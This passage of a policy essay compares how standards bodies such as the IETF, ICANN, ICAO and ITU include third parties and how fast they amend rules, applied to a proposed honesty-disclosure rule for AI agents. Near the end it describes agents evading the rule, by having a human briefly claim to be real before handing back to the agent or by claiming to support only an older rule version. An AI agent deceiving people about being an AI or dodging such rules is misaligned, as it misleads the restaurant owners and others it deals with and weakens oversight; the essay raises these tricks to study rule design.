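A summary can also omit minority views, whoever writes it. The draft minutes name six people who were active in the chat but don't record what they wrote. People who miss the meeting, as most third parties would, will learn about it mainly from the summary, so it matters that readers can check the recording and the chat log.

### Lotteries, seats and money

The IETF's random draw can only pick from people who already attend its meetings. If 5 per cent of volunteers came from consumer or tenants' groups, a committee of ten would have no such member about 60 per cent of the time. A lottery among the general public would include a wider range of people. In 2021 the Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change, though no government had to follow their advice. Such a group could sensibly decide how honest an agent should be with strangers,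 but it would be less suited to following a draft through two years of revisions.

Reserving seats for a group would guarantee it a presence. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which like the Agentic AI Foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, has a separate advisory body for "end users" and lets them elect two of the 11 members of its main technical committee. Companies that sell the software don't qualify, but Bucknall and colleagues explain that an end user there is an organisation that runs the technology itself. In a body for agents, that definition would give a seat to Mack's landlord but not to Mack. To represent people like Mack, the seats would have to be reserved for third parties, and somebody would have to decide which groups speak for them.

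Money is often the main obstacle to taking part. The IETF waives fees for remote participants, and by Digital Watch's account nearly 40 per cent of its published standards have authors who never attended in person, which is encouraging for people who can't afford flights. But a waiver doesn't pay for their time, and the figure doesn't show how many of those authors had an employer that did. California has a more generous scheme for hearings on utility prices. Consumer groups that make a substantial contribution can claim their costs, which the utilities pay and pass on to customers. AI developers could fund advocates for third parties in a similar way, if an independent office chose who received the money.

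Paid advocates would still need some formal power. The human rights group at the IETF had people and persistence but could not make anyone use its guidelines. ICANN's users' committee had the formal right to request a report, and the one it requested led to a rule on expired domain names that ordinary domain holders needed. The best arrangement would probably be funded advocates who can put a subject on the agenda and demand a written answer. Developers might still have enough votes to block the result, but they would have to do so in public.

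### Signs that third parties are being heard

A body could keep a public record of every proposed change to its rulebook, including who proposed it, whom it would disadvantage and whether it reached the final text. Researchers could then compare proposals from third parties' representatives with similar ones from developers. They would have to separate easy requests, such as a clearer definition, from hard ones that protect third parties to a principal's disadvantage. For example, a tenants' group might ask that a landlord honour any extension its agent grants until the landlord has told the tenant otherwise. If the body never adopted proposals like that, it would be hard to believe that open meetings gave tenants much influence.

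Researchers should also survey people who have never heard of the body. They could ask a random sample of restaurant owners, tenants and suppliers who had dealt with agents for their complaints, then check how many of the most common ones had been on a working group's agenda in the past two years. If most had, the advocates would be doing their job. But if restaurant owners mainly complained about agents that book several tables and cancel all but one, and the working group had spent those two years on message formats, giving the same participants more seats would not help.

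## How fast the rules can be written and amended

Two years on message formats would be quick for an IETF working group. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the median document published in 2020 took 1,170 days, a little over three years, to get from first draft to publication. Anthropic's MCP went from launch to about 70,000 servers in 15 months. An IETF group that posted a first draft on the day MCP launched and worked at the 2020 median pace would publish in February 2028.

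Standards bodies can move faster when they think they must. ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2026) limits passengers to two power banks each and bans recharging them on board, because lithium batteries can catch fire in the cabin. An expert panel met on 6 October 2025 to analyse the problem, and the rule took effect on 27 March 2026.

| What the clock measures | Time | Source |
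|---|---|---|
| IETF: first draft to publication, median in 2001 | 469 days | McQuistin and colleagues |
| IETF: the same, in 2020 | 1,170 days | McQuistin and colleagues |
| ICANN: policy process, theoretical minimum | 263 days | Domain Incite |
| ICANN: five policies still awaiting the board, median so far | 2,191 days | Domain Incite |
| ICANN: 2012 application round to 2026 round | About 14 years | Nemethi |
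| ICAO: proposal to adoption of a standard, typical | About 2 years | ICAO |
| ICAO: panel meeting to effect, power banks | 172 days | ICAO |
| ICAO: signature to effect, treaty amendment | 9 years 8 months | ICAO |
| ITU: comment period on the quicker approval route | 4 weeks | ITU approval rules |
| ITU: interval between Plenipotentiary Conferences | 4 years | ITU |
| MCP: launch to about 70,000 servers | About 15 months | Bucknall and colleagues |

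These periods start and end at different points. The ITU's four weeks begin only when a study group has finished its text, which may have taken years. ICAO's two years end at adoption, before states have had a chance to object or have changed their own laws. The IETF figures cover all the documents it publishes in the RFC series, including some that aren't standards.

The IETF has slowed down, and participants seem to spend the extra time revising. McQuistin and colleagues found that documents that took longer also went through more drafts. Page counts had barely changed, so longer documents don't explain the slowdown. Christian Huitema's study, published by the RFC Editor, examined a sample of documents approved in 2018. They took an average of three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group, so speeding up the final reviews would save a few months at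 most. *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024) gives a much higher figure, six to eight years, but the slides don't explain how Huston calculated it.

ICANN's figure of 263 days is for a case in which everyone agrees from the start and staff are never short of time, which Domain Incite called "a completely fanciful, largely theoretical scenario". The figure of 2,191 days probably overstates the usual wait, because the queue no longer includes policies that the board approved quickly. But the board has become a source of delay. The GNSO Council (2025), ICANN's names council, complained that the board now regularly rejects recommendations the community has agreed on, sometimes causing delays of several years.

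Drafting also took up less than half of the 14 years between application rounds. GNSO's *Policy Briefing* (2021) reports that the working group on the new round had finished by May 2021, but ICANN did not open the application window until April 2026. Domain Incite reported that ICANN had offered its board two ways to prepare for the round after the policy was written. One would take five years and cost $125 million, and the other would take 18 months and cost about half as much.

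### From a published rule to a used one

Engineers wrote the IPv6 standard in a few years, but networks have been much slower to adopt it. The older system, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so the IETF published a first specification of IPv6 in December 1995 and a revised one in 1998. Twenty-eight years after the revision, about 50 per cent of internet users have IPv6, by Google's count, which Bucknall and colleagues consulted in October 2026.

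IPv4 and IPv6 don't work together, so a network that adopted IPv6 in 2000 had to keep running IPv4 too, paying for both to reach the same websites. Many networks found it cheaper to let hundreds of customers share one IPv4 address.

Aviation has the same trouble with rules that require new equipment. In a paper to ICAO's Assembly in 2022, the United States listed standards whose deadlines the industry had struggled to meet, including one for cockpit recorders that store 25 hours of sound. Somebody has to design the recorder, regulators have to approve it and airlines have to fit it. The United States suggested issuing some rules as recommended practices first and making them standards once people knew what they involved.

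The disclosure rule should spread faster than IPv6 among agents that run on a developer's own servers, where retraining reaches every customer. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the models behind agents change every few months, which can bring new weaknesses but also fixes. The gains are less secure than IPv6's, though, because developers have to train each new model to be honest and check that the training worked, whereas a router that supports IPv6 will keep supporting it. Operators who downloaded a model before the amendment may never update it.

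### What makes a rule easier to change

Treaty negotiators can keep the treaty short and put the detail in annexes. The Chicago Convention has 96 articles, and ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices outside them. Amending the articles is very slow. In October 2016 governments signed an amendment to add four seats to ICAO's Council, and it took effect only on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it. ATC News' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026) reported that ICAO had called a meeting for 19 and 20 November to fill the seats. With 40 members instead of 36, the Council will need 27 votes to adopt a standard, up from 24. If ICAO's standards were in the treaty, most would be decades out of date. The drawback is that a parliament that ratified the Convention in the 1940s agreed in advance to thousands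 of rules that nobody had yet written.

ICAO saves more time by counting silence as agreement once the Council has adopted a standard. This disadvantages small states most. The Assembly resolution that the American paper proposed to update acknowledges that many states have difficulty keeping up with frequent amendments. A government with few aviation lawyers can end up bound by a standard because none of them had time to read it. The same resolution offers some protection by calling for at least three months for states to comment on a draft, another three to object after adoption, and no more than one change to any annex in a calendar year.

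The power bank rule avoided most of this because it is in a technical manual, which an annex requires states to follow. The Council could approve the change and apply it the same day. Thirty-six governments thus made a rule for passengers from 193 countries. There seems to have been little objection, since no country wants fires on aircraft. A rule made this way would meet more resistance if it made one country's AI agents less profitable.

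ICANN can act faster still in an emergency. Its contracts let two-thirds of the board impose a temporary policy for up to a year, without a vote of the names council, if the security or stability of the domain name system requires it. The board used this power for the WHOIS directory in May 2018, and ICANN then started an expedited process to write a permanent replacement. ICANN recorded that governments praised a later group in that process for producing its first report in under six months. But registrars did not have to comply with the full permanent policy until August 2025. An interim policy kept the emergency measures in force until then, so rules that companies never voted on lasted, in substance, for about seven years.

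Software developers rely on version numbers. Each side of a connection lists the versions it supports, and the two use the newest one they share. MCP, which identifies its versions by date, introduced a flawed method of registering for access in March 2025 and a replacement eight months later, in November. Developers can also leave an extension point, a place in the message for fields defined later. Older software ignores fields it doesn't recognise.

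Versions and extension points let a standard change with almost no one's consent, because nobody has to upgrade. That is a weakness in a rule of conduct, because an agent could avoid an amended disclosure rule by claiming to support only the old version. Restaurants would need a date after which their software refused such agents, and choosing that date would again raise the question of whose consent is needed.

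A rule's wording can also reduce the need to amend it. An ICAO Assembly paper called for standards that specify outcomes, so that they would still apply when technology changed. The disclosure rule would need fewer amendments if it required an honest answer to "anyone or anything that asks". But broader wording also gives more power to whoever interprets the rule.

### One central body or several

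In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether one international body would govern AI better than a patchwork of institutions. They looked at trade, climate and other fields in which governments had tried both.

Evidence from trade talks suggests that small groups agree faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut. Agreement on new technology is harder still when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI.

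A central body may also be hard to correct. Lobbyists can focus on one body, which makes it easier to capture. Governments may keep it even if it works badly, and its existence gives them an excuse not to try something better. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless members renew it. However, opponents of a rule with a sunset clause only have to wait for it to expire.

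On the other hand, a patchwork of bodies forces everyone to choose which ones to take part in. Zambia might be able to send an official to one AI body, but not to all of the IETF, the ITU, the Agentic AI Foundation and the new organisation in Shanghai. The bodies can also work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to HFCs, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut emissions.

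When more than one body could handle an issue, powerful states can "forum shop" by taking it to whichever suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property and trade out of a UN body where developing countries were pressing the subject, and eventually into the World Trade Organization. Weaker parties occasionally do this too. Campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving a slow UN forum for a new one.

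Cihon and colleagues don't conclude that either one central body or several separate ones would be better. They think a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one would be worse than having several. For agents, the case for a single forum seems stronger for conduct than for formats. If there were two competing disclosure rules, an operator could follow the less strict one, whereas competing message formats are a nuisance that software can handle by translating between them.

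Defenders of slow procedures argue that delay protects a rule from people who want to rush it through. The proposed sale of .org is a good example. More than five months passed between the announcement and ICANN's refusal, which gave charities time to organise and California's attorney general time to intervene. The sale might well have gone through if ICANN had been able to approve it in two weeks.

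But delay only helps outsiders who know what is happening and can afford to keep participating. A restaurant owner can't pay an engineer to follow a draft for three years, as Cisco can. The time a finished policy spends waiting for ICANN's board doesn't give anyone a better chance to improve it, either. A guaranteed notice period, like ICAO's three months for comments, would provide much of the same protection with less delay.

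### One amendment on five calendars

Suppose someone proposes a small change to the disclosure rule on 4 January 2027. The change would require an agent to give the same truthful answers in machine-readable form when another agent asks.

The companies would be fastest. If the six signatories of the White House Accord spent four weeks drafting, they could sign on 1 February. Training takes longer, but the new behaviour might reach customers in models released by 1 May 2027. That date is a guess, since no group of developers has yet adopted a common rule of this kind.

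Amending a treaty would be the slowest route. Suppose governments had written the disclosure rule into the treaty's own articles and signed an amendment to it on 4 January without any negotiation. If they ratified the amendment as quickly as they ratified the four extra Council seats, it would take effect on 10 September 2036 and bind only the states that had ratified it.

A body that used the shortcut ICAO took for power banks could bring a change into force on 25 June 2027. ICAO's usual procedure would lead to adoption in about January 2029, and states could object for another three months. An IETF group working at the 2020 median pace would publish on 19 March 2030, and compliance would still be voluntary.

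So a treaty body with a good emergency procedure could be less than two months behind the companies, and speed of amendment alone is a weak reason to leave the rules to them. The companies' bigger advantage is that they already exist, while a treaty body for agents would have to be created. Governments would first have to negotiate the treaty and sign it. The Chicago Convention then took more than two years to come into force, and at that pace a treaty on agents signed in January 2027 would not be in force until about May 2029.

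### How fast is fast enough?

Whether a rule can be amended quickly enough depends on how soon people find ways round it. For example, an operator might have a human come on the line for a few seconds to say "No, I'm a real person", then hand the call back to the agent. ICAO's ordinary procedure would be quick enough if that trick took three years to become common, but even the faster power bank route would be too late if it took three months.

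Nobody has yet measured whether a standards body can amend its rules as fast as agents find ways around them, but it would not be difficult. Researchers could phone a few hundred booking agents every month, note each new way of avoiding the question, and record how long it takes to appear in a tenth of the calls. They should also time how long it takes, once an amendment takes effect, for nine in ten agents to follow it. A body is fast enough if it can usually amend the rule and reach that level of compliance before a new trick appears in a tenth of the calls. A simpler trial, which could start sooner, would give the same one-sentence amendment to an IETF working group, an ITU study group and MCP's maintainers on the same day, and record how long each takes to produce a text that agents are using.
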